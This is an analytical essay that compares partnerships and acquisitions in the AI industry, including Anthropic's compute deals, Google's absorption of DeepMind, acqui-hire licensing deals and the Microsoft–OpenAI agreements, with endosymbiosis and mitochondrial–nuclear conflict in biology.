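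Anthropic is also setting up its own data centres under a plan called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. It will therefore rely less on cloud providers but more on landlords and chip companies such as Broadcom, its largest infrastructure partner.

Cloud companies have taken a similar step by designing chips. Google and Amazon developed their own partly to buy fewer from Nvidia, and OpenAI announced a chip with Broadcom in 2025. Google's effort later created a new dependence, because Anthropic now relies on Google's chips. Companies that design chips still depend on TSMC, which makes most of these in-house chips as well as Nvidia's. Musk's planned factory, Terafab, is meant to reduce that dependence, though Chen judges that TSMC's manufacturing lead strengthens its bargaining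 position there too. An advanced factory would probably still need ASML's machines.

Suppliers are also moving into their customers' work. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all train their own models, and Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open models. If a supplier's own models became good enough, it could manage without outside developers and keep the compute for itself.

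These efforts fit Nguyen and van Baalen's result that partners seldom give up the ability to live alone. The alga *Braarudosphaera*, which can survive without its nitroplast, is a closer parallel to Anthropic than the mitochondrion's host is, because Anthropic could replace any one of its cloud providers, given enough time and money.

### Why rival developers are substitutes

Trade between suppliers and developers does little to bring the developers together. Google already designs chips, runs data centres and trains models, so it combines several links of the chain in a single company. If other developers merged with their suppliers, the result would be a few larger organisations still competing with one another. (This is an inference from the structure of the industry.)

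Developers' contracts with customers indicate how easily one model can replace another. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic is trying to sign them to longer contracts by offering lower prices in exchange for a guaranteed minimum. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, far less than the hundreds of billions it had promised its suppliers.

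Customers seem to respond when a rival improves. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026 but by only 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models were less useful than competing ones, citing the strength of OpenAI's Astra and complaints about several Claude models. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip and customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data. Growth of 144 per cent in a quarter would have been hard to repeat, so we cannot infer from the slowdown alone how many customers moved to OpenAI. Still, if the developers' products were complements, we would not expect one developer's progress to hurt another's sales.

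Developers differ in whom they serve. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, whereas OpenAI has a very large consumer service. Some customers buy from both, perhaps to have one model check another's work. But neither developer needs the other to make its product, and customers who combine the two models can replace either.

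Anthropic's deals with SpaceX are a more serious counterexample. SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic, yet between May and October 2026 SpaceX agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. That is more than Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon over ten years. Rivals can therefore become complementary, but SpaceX is supplying Nvidia chips in data centres, not its own Grok models. The deals may also be easy to end. According to inter.capital, either side could end an agreement worth up to $45 billion, apparently the first of these deals, with 90 days' notice.

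If SpaceX found renting out compute more profitable than training models, it might eventually stop training them. Specialisation would then have turned it from a rival of the other developers into their supplier, but those developers would have no more reason to join together than before.

### Could rivals divide the work between them?

Developers could in principle choose to complement one another, with one specialising in testing models for dangerous behaviour, another in protecting them from theft and a third in scientific research. The earlier example suggests why this would be difficult even if returns to specialisation accelerated. Specialising let each company make 50 products instead of 25. But if both sell to the same customers and the price halves when total output doubles, the customers get the whole benefit. Each company earns the same as before and now risks its partner failing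 to deliver. A chipmaker and a developer avoid this problem because they sell different things.

Scientific research is probably the hardest of these areas to hand over. A general model can write software, do accounts and help with research, so a developer that gave up one subject would save little on training. It would lose more by giving up general models altogether. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's central plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A developer that believes this will not leave general models to a competitor in return for a monopoly on chemistry. An agreement between competitors to divide customers or markets would also usually be illegal in the United States, even if nobody could show that it raised prices.

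Safety testing looks more promising. Testers can reuse methods and experience from one model on the next, so returns to specialisation may well accelerate, and developers do not compete to sell tests to the same customers. But a tester needs access to a model before its release. A rival with that access could learn how the model works, or delay the release by reporting a nonexistent problem. An independent organisation has less reason to do either. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company, which brings in specialised testers without making Anthropic depend on another developer.

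Security has a similar difficulty. Companies could share the cost of finding weaknesses in software they all use, and none would have to reveal its models. Relying on another company to guard the models is riskier, because whoever controls access to a model's weights could copy them. A developer might accept that risk from a cloud company whose business depends on keeping customers' data safe, but a rival laboratory would have much more to gain from a theft.

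## When a large partner absorbs a small one, who gains?

Most AI developers pay heavily to avoid depending on one supplier. Some smaller labs have instead joined a large technology company, much as one cell can come to live inside another. Biologists have often called such pairs of cells mutualisms, meaning that each partner does better together than alone, but some now doubt that the enclosed partner benefits.

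Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon argued in a 2017 paper that in many supposed mutualisms of this kind, one partner is simply using the other. *Endosymbiosis* (2022), a textbook chapter that cites them, explains that costs and benefits depend on the point of reference. Partners that cannot live apart today, such as mitochondria and their hosts, need not both have gained at first. They could have become dependent on each other because the host lost an ability that the bacterium supplied and one of the bacterium's essential genes moved into the host's DNA.

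Keeling has also studied *Euplotes*, a single-celled organism that needs bacteria living inside it to survive. UBC Science's *Hostage situation or harmony?* (2017) describes how *Euplotes* takes up *Polynucleobacter* bacteria from the water and later replaces them with fresh ones. Keeling compares the bacteria to prisoners on death row, because they are safe and well fed for a while but have no future. A free-living relative may therefore do better than one inside a host, however much food the host provides.

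Sometimes the smaller partner is the exploiter. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) cites a reconstruction of the ancestry of 42 kinds of bacteria that now benefit their hosts. The reconstruction suggested that 32 began as parasites and 9 as mutualists, with one unclear.

### An experiment that measured both partners

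To find out who gains, researchers need to grow each partner with and without the other. *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis* (Lowe, Minter and colleagues, 2016) reports this test on *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled pond organism that houses hundreds of green algae called *Chlorella*. The algae provide sugar and oxygen, and the host provides nitrogen. Both can live alone. The researchers varied the light, which the algae need for photosynthesis, and the supply of bacteria that the host eats.

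Hosts without algae grew at the same rate regardless of light. Hosts with algae died off in the dark, did no better than hosts without algae in moderate light, and grew fastest in bright light. They grew five times as fast as hosts without algae when food was scarce and the light was bright, and about twice as fast when food was plentiful.

Light affected the algae differently. Algae grown alone became more abundant as the light increased, but the total number inside hosts fell in bright light. Lowe and colleagues concluded that hosts kept fewer algae when each one produced more sugar. The light itself probably did not cause the fall, because free algae thrived in it. The enclosed algae also used light less efficiently than free ones, which suggests that their hosts restricted their nitrogen. Some algae escaped into the surrounding water, but only in low light, when the host gained nothing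 by keeping them. There was no light level at which both partners benefited.

Corals show a similar imbalance. Sørensen and colleagues report that the algae in corals double in number every 3 days when they live freely, but only every 70 to 100 days inside a coral. They give the coral about 95 per cent of what they make by photosynthesis.

*Paramecium*'s algae may benefit more from the partnership in nutrient-poor water. Okada, Fujiwara and colleagues (2025), in *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis contributes to survival*, grew both partners in the light without prey or any outside source of nitrogen. Free algae roughly doubled in a week and then almost stopped multiplying, and by day 14 many were pale or broken. Hosts without algae died. Together, the partners survived for up to five weeks, and the number of algae in each host stayed steady. The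 host digested some of its algae throughout, and the nutrients this released helped the rest multiply. An individual alga might therefore be eaten while its lineage outlasted its free relatives.

Jenkins (2024), in *Mutualism on the edge*, considers the partnership generally beneficial to both sides, partly because the host protects its algae from predators and viruses. Lowe and colleagues' experiments included neither danger. The algae may also be partly protected from the host itself, because a host that digests many at once releases genetic material that interferes with its own genes. Jenkins describes the result as a stalemate. The experiments are compatible because they tested different conditions. Together they suggest that the algae gain only where living outside the host is difficult enough.

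### How an enclosed cell loses its independence

Brockhurst, Cameron and Beckerman (2024), in *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis*, give a verbal, not mathematical, explanation of how capture could lead to dependence. Two unrelated species that have just come together are unlikely to have the same interests, so their partnership is unlikely to benefit both at first. If the host benefits and can keep the symbiont, the host's interest is enough to explain the union. The symbiont then adapts to life inside the host.

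A symbiont can lose its independence gradually as it loses genes it no longer uses, as the ancestor of the mitochondrion did. This happens much faster if a mutation that helps the symbiont inside the host directly harms it outside. In one experiment, researchers replaced a bacterium that stinkbugs need with ordinary laboratory *E. coli*. Within two years, the *E. coli* had evolved into a useful partner, but it grew less well alone. A single mutation in either of two genes was enough to make the original *E. coli* strain useful to the insects.

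This trade-off is not universal. When researchers grew the squid's luminous bacteria outside their host, some populations became better at living both alone and in squid. Brockhurst and colleagues' account of how dependence can arise quickly is plausible, but it need not apply to every symbiont.

The amoeba *Paulinella* shows how far a host's control can go. Neither the amoeba nor its photosynthetic organelle can now survive alone. Gabr, Stephens and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Loss of key endosymbiont genes may facilitate early host control*, traced which partner has the genes for making the building blocks of DNA and RNA. One building block takes six steps to make. The organelle has genes for five of them, but only the host has the gene for the remaining step, so in principle the host could halt production by withholding a single enzyme.

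Gabr and colleagues suggest that the organelle lost genes at random and the host's copies made up for the losses. The host would then have gained control without replacing the organelle's whole system. They inferred this from the partners' genes and did not test whether the host uses this control to regulate the organelle.

### More descendants, less freedom

A lineage that loses its independence may still leave more descendants than it would have on its own. Sørensen and colleagues describe a mathematical model by Richard Law and Ulf Dieckmann in which a host captures and exploits a "victim" species. If avoiding capture takes up enough of a free victim's resources, victims reproduce faster inside the host than outside, and both species then benefit when hosts pass victims on to their own offspring.

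Suppose a victim would have 10 offspring in a world without hosts (these figures are invented). Where there are hosts, a free victim has only 6 because it must defend itself, while an enclosed victim has 7. The enclosed victim has 1 more than its free neighbours but 3 fewer than it would have without hosts. Lowe and colleagues grew their free algae in cultures without hosts, so they made the second comparison. Algae could do worse inside a host than in those cultures and still do better than free algae in a pond full of *Paramecium*.

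Partners may also become dependent before they have fully merged. Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale (2025), in *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses*, modelled two traits in each partner. One is how much of its ability to grow alone it gives up to grow as part of the pair, and the other is how strongly it tends to stay and reproduce with its partner. Each trait ranges from 0 to 1, and the pair's growth rate is proportional to the product of all four values. If every value is ½, each partner has halved its ability to grow alone, but the pair grows at only a sixteenth of its maximum rate. In the early stages of the model, mutual dependence evolved faster than joint reproduction. When the environment could support only a limited number of pairs, a complete merger sometimes never evolved.

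A lab inside a larger company could similarly come to need its parent's money and computers while the parent could still close it and carry on, though this is an inference, since the model concerns cells. To judge whether the lab has gained, we can treat its budget and staff as the equivalent of an organism's population size. Its independence is its power to decide what it builds and how others use its products.

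### DeepMind inside Google

Google bought the London lab DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. DeepMind had fewer than a hundred employees and little revenue. Its founders got Google to promise not to use DeepMind's technology for weapons or surveillance. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board but never publicly named its members.

DeepMind gained a great deal when measured by numbers. It grew to thousands of people and had access to far more computing power than it could have bought alone. In 2019 its parent company wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. Two DeepMind researchers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

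DeepMind was less successful in keeping its independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking a separate legal structure, of a kind that non-profit organisations use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The talks ended without an agreement. DeepMind had no obvious way to force one, since Google owned it and paid for most of its work.

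In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, to form Google DeepMind. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis headed the new unit. The smaller partner's leader therefore gained authority over more of Google's research, even as the lab became more closely tied to Google's products. The enclosed algae have no equivalent, because an alga cannot be put in charge of part of its host.

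Whether DeepMind gained overall depends, as with the algae, on what we compare it with. An independent DeepMind would have had to compete with Google for researchers and computing power. It might have failed, or it might have found another backer and kept more control, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for a time. We can't observe what would have happened, so DeepMind's growth under Google doesn't show that it had to sell to grow.

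### Hiring the founders and licensing the models

In 2024 and 2025, large companies found a way to absorb a lab without buying it. They hired its leaders and some of its staff, and paid for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The original company continued to exist and could still use its own models. The prices below come from news reports.

| Lab | Buyer and date | What moved | Reported price | What became of the rest |
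|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | Two of three founders, most of about 70 staff, a licence | About $650 million | Turned from a consumer chatbot to business software |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | Chief executive, about two-thirds of staff, a licence | About $330 million | Continued with a much smaller team |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | Both founders, about 30 of 130 staff, a licence | About $2.7 billion | Bankruptcy in October 2026 |
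| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | Chief executive, about 40 staff, a licence | About $2.4 billion | Cognition, another AI company, bought it three days later |

In each case the buyer now directs the people who moved, while the original company's new managers or owners decide what happens to the rest. This differs from endosymbiosis, in which the whole cell goes inside. A closer parallel is a kind of host that Okada and colleagues mention, which eats algae but keeps their chloroplasts working for a while. The host takes the part it can use and has no need to keep the alga alive. (The comparison with these deals is an inference.)

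Character.AI is the clearest case of what can happen to the company left behind. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters chosen by users. Google later paid to bring them back and buy out the company's investors. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Character.AI kept its users, but it stopped trying to build the most capable models and relied more on models from other developers.

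Character.AI also faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In January 2026 it and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle several of these cases. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy that October. In December it said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The service would continue and users' data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

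Google had reportedly paid over eighty times as much two years earlier. The gap shows how differently a deal can turn out for a lab's leaders and investors and for the company they leave behind. It does not measure what the founders and licence were worth, because the two prices cover different things and the lawsuits probably reduced the later one.

The remaining employees of Windsurf, which made coding software, came close to the same position. OpenAI had agreed to buy the whole company for about $3 billion, but the agreement collapsed, reportedly in part over Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Google then hired the chief executive and the research team, and many of the employees left behind expected to receive little. Cognition later bought the product, the brand and the rest of the business, and said that every remaining employee would share in the proceeds. Nothing in Google's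 deal ensured that a second buyer would appear.

### xAI and Cursor inside SpaceX

SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk controls, acquired his AI company xAI in February 2026. The deal covered all of xAI, including its Grok models, its data centres and the social network X. xAI's investors exchanged their shares for SpaceX shares. Musk ran both companies before the merger and the combined company after it, so control barely changed.

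This merger is more like one between relatives than the capture of a stranger, because Musk already had a large stake in both companies. He therefore had a reason to give weight to each company's profits before they merged. Some of the other shareholders had no such reason until they held shares in the same company.

SpaceX also bought Cursor, a tool for writing code with AI, and had renamed it Grok Build by December 2026. Before the purchase, Cursor let programmers choose between models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX now decides which models the tool promotes, and it has a reason to steer programmers towards Grok. The other developers lose an independent customer, which could matter to them even though Cursor was never their main rival in training general models.

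### What people can do that organelles cannot

*Friends with benefits, or exploitation?* (Jagatia, 2016) compares the algae in Lowe and colleagues' experiment to underpaid employees. The biology doesn't fully apply to people, because underpaid employees can ask for more or resign, and a lab's owners can refuse to sell. Founders and investors may also prefer the money to independence. A cell can't be compensated for giving up its descendants, because it has no other use for the compensation.

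An organelle that has lost the genes it needs to live alone can't leave its host and start a competing lineage, but researchers can leave the company that absorbed their lab and take much of what they know with them. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, left Google in 2022 and co-founded Inflection. Microsoft hired him two years later. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind and co-founded the French developer Mistral in 2023. By mid-February 2026, half of xAI's twelve founders had left.

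Companies try to limit these departures. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had contracts that barred some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year, during which the company kept paying them. California generally does not enforce such agreements. Companies can also keep people by offering pay that depends on staying, or access to scarce computing power. Access to computing power is closer to *Paulinella*'s control of its organelle, because researchers may be free to leave but unable to continue their work elsewhere. But a rival or an investor can supply what they lack, as investors did each time former employees raised money for a new lab.

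### How competition authorities treated the deals

Competition authorities normally examine a purchase before it happens if the companies or the price are large enough. DeepMind had too little revenue to attract much attention in 2014. A 2019 review for the British government, led by the economist Jason Furman, counted over 400 acquisitions by the five largest technology companies in ten years and found that authorities had blocked none of them.

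American merger rules require companies to report large purchases of shares or assets, but usually not hiring people or buying a non-exclusive licence. A company that does both can get most of what it wants from a lab without waiting for approval.

In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, even though Microsoft had bought no shares, because a team of employees and their know-how could count as a business. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was too small a competitor for its loss to matter much. Germany's competition authority also regarded the deal as a merger but said it couldn't intervene because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The European Commission closed its review after the EU's highest court limited the Commission's power to examine deals below the usual thresholds.

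In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission looked into the Inflection and Adept deals, and the Justice Department reportedly examined Google's deal with Character.AI. In January 2026 the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said it would look more closely at whether companies were using such deals to avoid review. The British decision matters most for later cases because it established that authorities can treat hiring a team as a merger. But testing how much each deal reduces competition may miss the combined effect of many small deals.

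### Safety promises and the number of rivals

When a lab joins a larger company, the parent can change the lab's promises. DeepMind's sale to Google included a restriction on weapons and surveillance, and Google adopted similar limits for the whole company in 2018. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for those purposes, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. DeepMind could no longer maintain the stricter rule alone.

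Something similar happened to DeepMind's work in health. DeepMind had set up an independent panel to review its use of British patients' data, but the panel ended when Google took over the health team, beginning in 2018. The panel depended on the company it was reviewing. An outside body with a legal right to enforce a promise could have survived the reorganisation.

Hiring a team creates a different problem, because the team's safety commitments may stay with its old company. Inflection was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight months later, most of its staff worked for Microsoft. Microsoft had made the same commitments, so little may have changed in that case. But if the hiring company had promised less, the staff could have continued their work under weaker rules, because their former company's commitments, though still in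 place, would no longer have covered them.

Absorption can also strengthen safety work. A large company has more money for testing and security, and more to lose from an accident. It can also apply one set of rules to previously separate teams. The outcome depends on whether its managers want stricter rules than the lab had, so a lab that cares about safety has reason, before selling, to put its conditions into a contract that outsiders can enforce.

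In Armstrong and colleagues' model, races with fewer competitors were usually safer. But when every team knows the others' capabilities, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. The table applies that model to an invented example with an enmity of 0.5 and three teams whose capabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5.

| What happens | Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
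| No merger | 0.1 | 80% |
| The leader absorbs the third team and gains no capability | 0.1 | 80% |
| The leader absorbs the second team and gains no capability | 0.4 | 20% |
| The second team absorbs the third and rises to 0.85 | 0.05 | 90% |

The 2024 deals were closest to the last row. Microsoft, Amazon and Google were trying to strengthen their own models when OpenAI was widely seen as the leader, and none of the labs they drew on was OpenAI's closest rival. In this model, such deals reduce the number of teams but make the race more dangerous if they help a follower catch up. To get the benefit in the third row, the leading developers would have to merge with each other, and competition authorities would have far more reason to block that than Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

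## How much conflict remains in a long and profitable partnership?

An absorbed partner can still have different interests from its host. Mitochondria have long been unable to leave their host cells, yet in many flowering plants some of their genes still gain at the expense of genes in the nucleus. Microsoft and OpenAI have been partners only since 2019 and remain separate companies. Between October 2025 and April 2026 they rewrote their agreement twice and loosened most of the ties between them, while OpenAI's spending with Microsoft kept growing. We therefore can't judge whether two partners are merging just by looking at conflict and profit. We also need to know what they disagree about and whether they can leave.

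### Why mitochondria can gain by stopping pollen

Most flowering plants are hermaphrodites, so each plant makes both seeds and pollen. Both carry its nuclear genes to the next generation, but usually only seeds pass on its mitochondria, so making pollen doesn't help a mitochondrial gene spread. According to *Cytonuclear Genetic Incompatibilities in Plant Speciation*, a mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen can spread if the plant uses the saved energy to make more seeds. Biologists call this cytoplasmic male sterility. According to *Selfish genetic elements*, the English botanist Dan Lewis's description of this conflict was one of the earliest clear statements that genes within one organism can have opposing interests.

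The table compares a hermaphrodite with a male-sterile plant, which is in effect a female, when females are still rare. The seed numbers are invented.

| | Hermaphrodite | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds it makes | 100 | 130 |
| Seeds it fathers on other plants | 100 | 0 |
| Seeds that inherit its mitochondria | 100 | 130 |
| Seeds that inherit a particular copy of one of its nuclear genes | 100 | 65 |

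The last row is half the sum of the first two because each seed has an even chance of inheriting a particular copy of a parent's nuclear gene. When a plant loses its pollen, its mitochondrial genes benefit and its nuclear genes are harmed. The nuclear genes would benefit too only if the female plant made more than 200 seeds.

As females spread, pollen becomes scarce and each remaining hermaphrodite fathers more seeds. If half the plants in this example were female, and there was still enough pollen for every seed, a hermaphrodite would father 230 seeds on average. A given copy of a nuclear gene would then reach 165 seeds from a hermaphrodite and still only 65 from a female. Natural selection therefore increasingly favours restorers, the nuclear genes that bring pollen back.

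*Comparative genomic analysis of the compound Brassica napus Rf locus* explains how restorers work. The mitochondrial gene that causes sterility often combines pieces of ordinary mitochondrial genes with unfamiliar DNA. It makes a protein that probably interferes with the mitochondrion's work, although biologists understand how this stops pollen in only a few cases. The restorer generally acts after the cell has copied this gene into RNA, and reduces how much of the protein the cell makes. Each restorer works against one kind of sterility gene, so a new sterility gene can start the conflict again.

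If carrying a restorer lowers a plant's fitness, females and hermaphrodites can coexist indefinitely. Otherwise, the restorer would eventually spread to every plant and females would disappear, according to *Silene, a versatile model system*, a review of research on campions and their relatives. The mitochondrial gene would still be there, but nobody could detect it by looking at the plants.

Crosses between separate populations can expose this conflict. Aalto, Koelewijn and Savolainen (2013), in *Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Contributes to Hybrid Incompatibility Between Subspecies of Arabidopsis lyrata*, crossed two subspecies of a small rock cress and then bred from the hybrids. They made the cross in both directions because hybrids inherit their mitochondria from the mother. In one direction, almost a quarter of the hybrids' offspring were male-sterile. In one of four sets of crosses between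 hybrids and the parent subspecies, almost half the offspring were male-sterile. Three of four additional families also included male-sterile plants.

We would expect those proportions if one restorer gene made the difference (an inference from the ordinary rules of inheritance). A hybrid would have one working copy of the gene. A quarter of the offspring of two hybrids would inherit no working copy, as would half the offspring of a hybrid and a plant without one. In that case, the cross would have separated a sterility gene from the restorer that normally suppresses it.

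Nuclear genes do not always act together against the mitochondria. *Multilocus Sex Determination Revealed in Two Populations of Gynodioecious Wild Strawberry* describes a proposal that, in wild strawberries, one nuclear gene restores pollen and a second blocks the first.

Evidence of this conflict is much scarcer in animals. *No evidence for strong cytonuclear conflict over sex allocation*, a study of a hermaphrodite flatworm, cites only one clear case in animals of mitochondria causing complete male sterility. It occurs in fruit flies, and the mutation responsible may be harmful without benefiting the mitochondria.

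### Inheritance from one parent

Mitochondria can also compete with one another, as unrelated symbionts in one host do. A mutant that copies its DNA faster but produces less energy would spread within the cell while harming the organism. Organisms usually inherit mitochondria from only one parent, and the most widely held explanation is that this stops such mutants from spreading.

Suppose a mutant mitochondrion takes over every cell it enters and reduces its carrier's offspring by a fifth. In a stable population, each individual has two offspring on average, so a carrier has 1.6. If both parents pass on mitochondria, all 1.6 inherit the mutant and can pass it on, so the number of carriers grows by 60 per cent per generation while the mutant is rare. If only mothers pass on mitochondria, the mutant declines, because a female carrier has on average only 0.8 daughters and her sons cannot pass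 it on. Like a selfish mutant in a body that grows from one cell, it cannot spread into healthy lineages.

Bourke treats inheritance of organelles from one parent as the control that resolved conflict between nuclear and organelle genes before bodies evolved. *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria* instead favours the explanation that mixing different mitochondria in one cell is harmful. It also describes a theory that inheritance from one parent helps natural selection remove harmful mutations, by making mitochondria more alike within each cell and more different between cells.

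The rule also has many exceptions. Some species inherit organelles from the father or from both parents, and *Modes and mechanisms for the inheritance of mitochondria and plastids* notes increasingly common reports of animals receiving a few mitochondria from their fathers. A few paternal mitochondria need not undo the rule's benefit, but their presence makes it harder to argue that strict control of competition is essential.

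Inheritance through mothers restrains competition among mitochondria, but it also puts them in conflict with the nucleus, because pollen passes on nuclear genes and not mitochondria. This conflict is only about how the plant reproduces. Every seed contains both a nucleus and mitochondria, and neither can leave descendants without the other.

### Microsoft and OpenAI up to 2025

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and soon needed more computing power than donations could buy. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in it and became its exclusive cloud provider. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Microsoft announced another investment, reportedly of $10 billion over several years. OpenAI built the models, while Microsoft supplied the computers through its cloud service, Azure, and put the models into its own products.

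An unusual clause excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Microsoft's licence. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and its board would decide when the company had achieved it. The clause was meant to keep AGI under the control of OpenAI's non-profit, but it could also end Microsoft's access to new models once AGI was achieved. This would have given OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

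On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Within three days, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered Altman a job leading a new research group there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him. Altman returned to OpenAI within five days, with a mostly new board.

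The crisis showed that Microsoft's billions had bought it little formal control over OpenAI, but that it could offer OpenAI's staff other jobs. Nadella said at the time that Microsoft had the people, computing power and rights to continue alone if OpenAI disappeared. So even when the two companies were closest, Microsoft did not think it needed OpenAI to survive.

Each company then began to do more without the other. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, and in that year's annual report it added OpenAI to its list of competitors, according to Parameter. In January 2025 Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could buy new computing capacity elsewhere, provided Microsoft had the first chance to supply it. This allowed OpenAI to develop its Stargate data centres with Oracle.

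### Two new agreements in six months

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI's non-profit foundation held 26 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent.

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity, but OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to confirm it. Microsoft also gained the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, and could pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

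Friction continued under the new terms. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and to become the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

On 27 April the companies changed their agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now serve all its products on any cloud. Microsoft remained its main cloud partner, and new products would still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft could not and chose not to support them. The table sets out the main changes.

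| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI buys computing power | Only from Microsoft until January 2025, then Microsoft had first refusal | Anywhere, plus $250 billion of Azure services | Anywhere, with Microsoft as main cloud partner |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, but did not cover AGI | To 2032 for models and products, exclusive until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
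| Effect of reaching AGI | Microsoft loses access to new models, if OpenAI's board declares AGI | Exclusivity and revenue sharing end, if the expert panel confirms AGI | None on the licence or payments |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | A share of revenue until AGI | Same percentage to 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue from reselling its technology | A share of revenue | None |

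Investors seem to have thought that Microsoft lost more than it gained. Its shares fell about 3 per cent that day, while those of Amazon and Google's parent company rose slightly, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. But one day's share prices are weak evidence, and neither company has disclosed how much it paid the other under the old terms.

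One source of conflict disappeared when the payments stopped depending on AGI, because neither company can now gain money from the other by arguing over whether OpenAI has reached it.

### More money, less control

Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), records $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including OpenAI's revenue-share payments. This was about 7 per cent of Microsoft's total revenue of $331.8 billion. In the next three months, Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11 per cent of its revenue for that quarter. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, notes that this was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and devices.

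OpenAI is even more important to Microsoft's AI business. Microsoft said that in March 2026 this business was earning revenue at a rate of $37 billion a year. 杨's *微软AI营收严重依赖OpenAI，营收占比或达70%* explains that Bloomberg used that figure and the business's growth rate to estimate AI revenue of about $34 billion for the financial year. OpenAI's $24.1 billion would be about 70 per cent of that. The percentage is a rough estimate because Microsoft has not published a yearly total for its AI business.

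Some of this money may have originally come from Microsoft. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* raises this concern, because Microsoft has invested in its own largest AI customer. But Microsoft paid only about $0.3 billion of its $13 billion commitment between September 2025 and June 2026, bringing the total from $11.6 billion to $11.9 billion. OpenAI spent far more than that with Microsoft over those nine months, so most of the money must have come from other investors and OpenAI's own customers.

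OpenAI still depends heavily on Microsoft. Microsoft's revenue of $10 billion from OpenAI in a quarter is equivalent to $40 billion a year, and OpenAI's own annualised revenue was reportedly approaching $50 billion in October. If both figures are typical, they imply that OpenAI is spending the equivalent of about 80 per cent of its revenue on Microsoft's services and revenue share. A customer that spends this much would find it hard to switch providers quickly, whatever its contract allows.

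### Has the partnership become more like a merger?

OpenAI and Microsoft depend on each other less than they did, even though each now has more to lose if the partnership ends. OpenAI can buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Oracle as well as Microsoft, and can sell its products through any of them. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose a large customer and perhaps much of the $6 billion that OpenAI owed it in June 2026, but it would keep almost nine-tenths of its revenue. Microsoft would also have other models to offer, because it began using Anthropic's Claude in its Copilot office assistant in September 2025 and has invested in Anthropic.

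The original division of labour has weakened most. Microsoft started testing a model of its own in August 2025, and that November Mustafa Suleyman announced a Microsoft team to work towards superintelligence. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Microsoft was introducing its own frontier models and was free to compete directly with OpenAI. OpenAI, meanwhile, has been developing its own chip and arranging its own data centres. Microsoft still supplies most of the partnership's computing, and OpenAI supplies most of its models.

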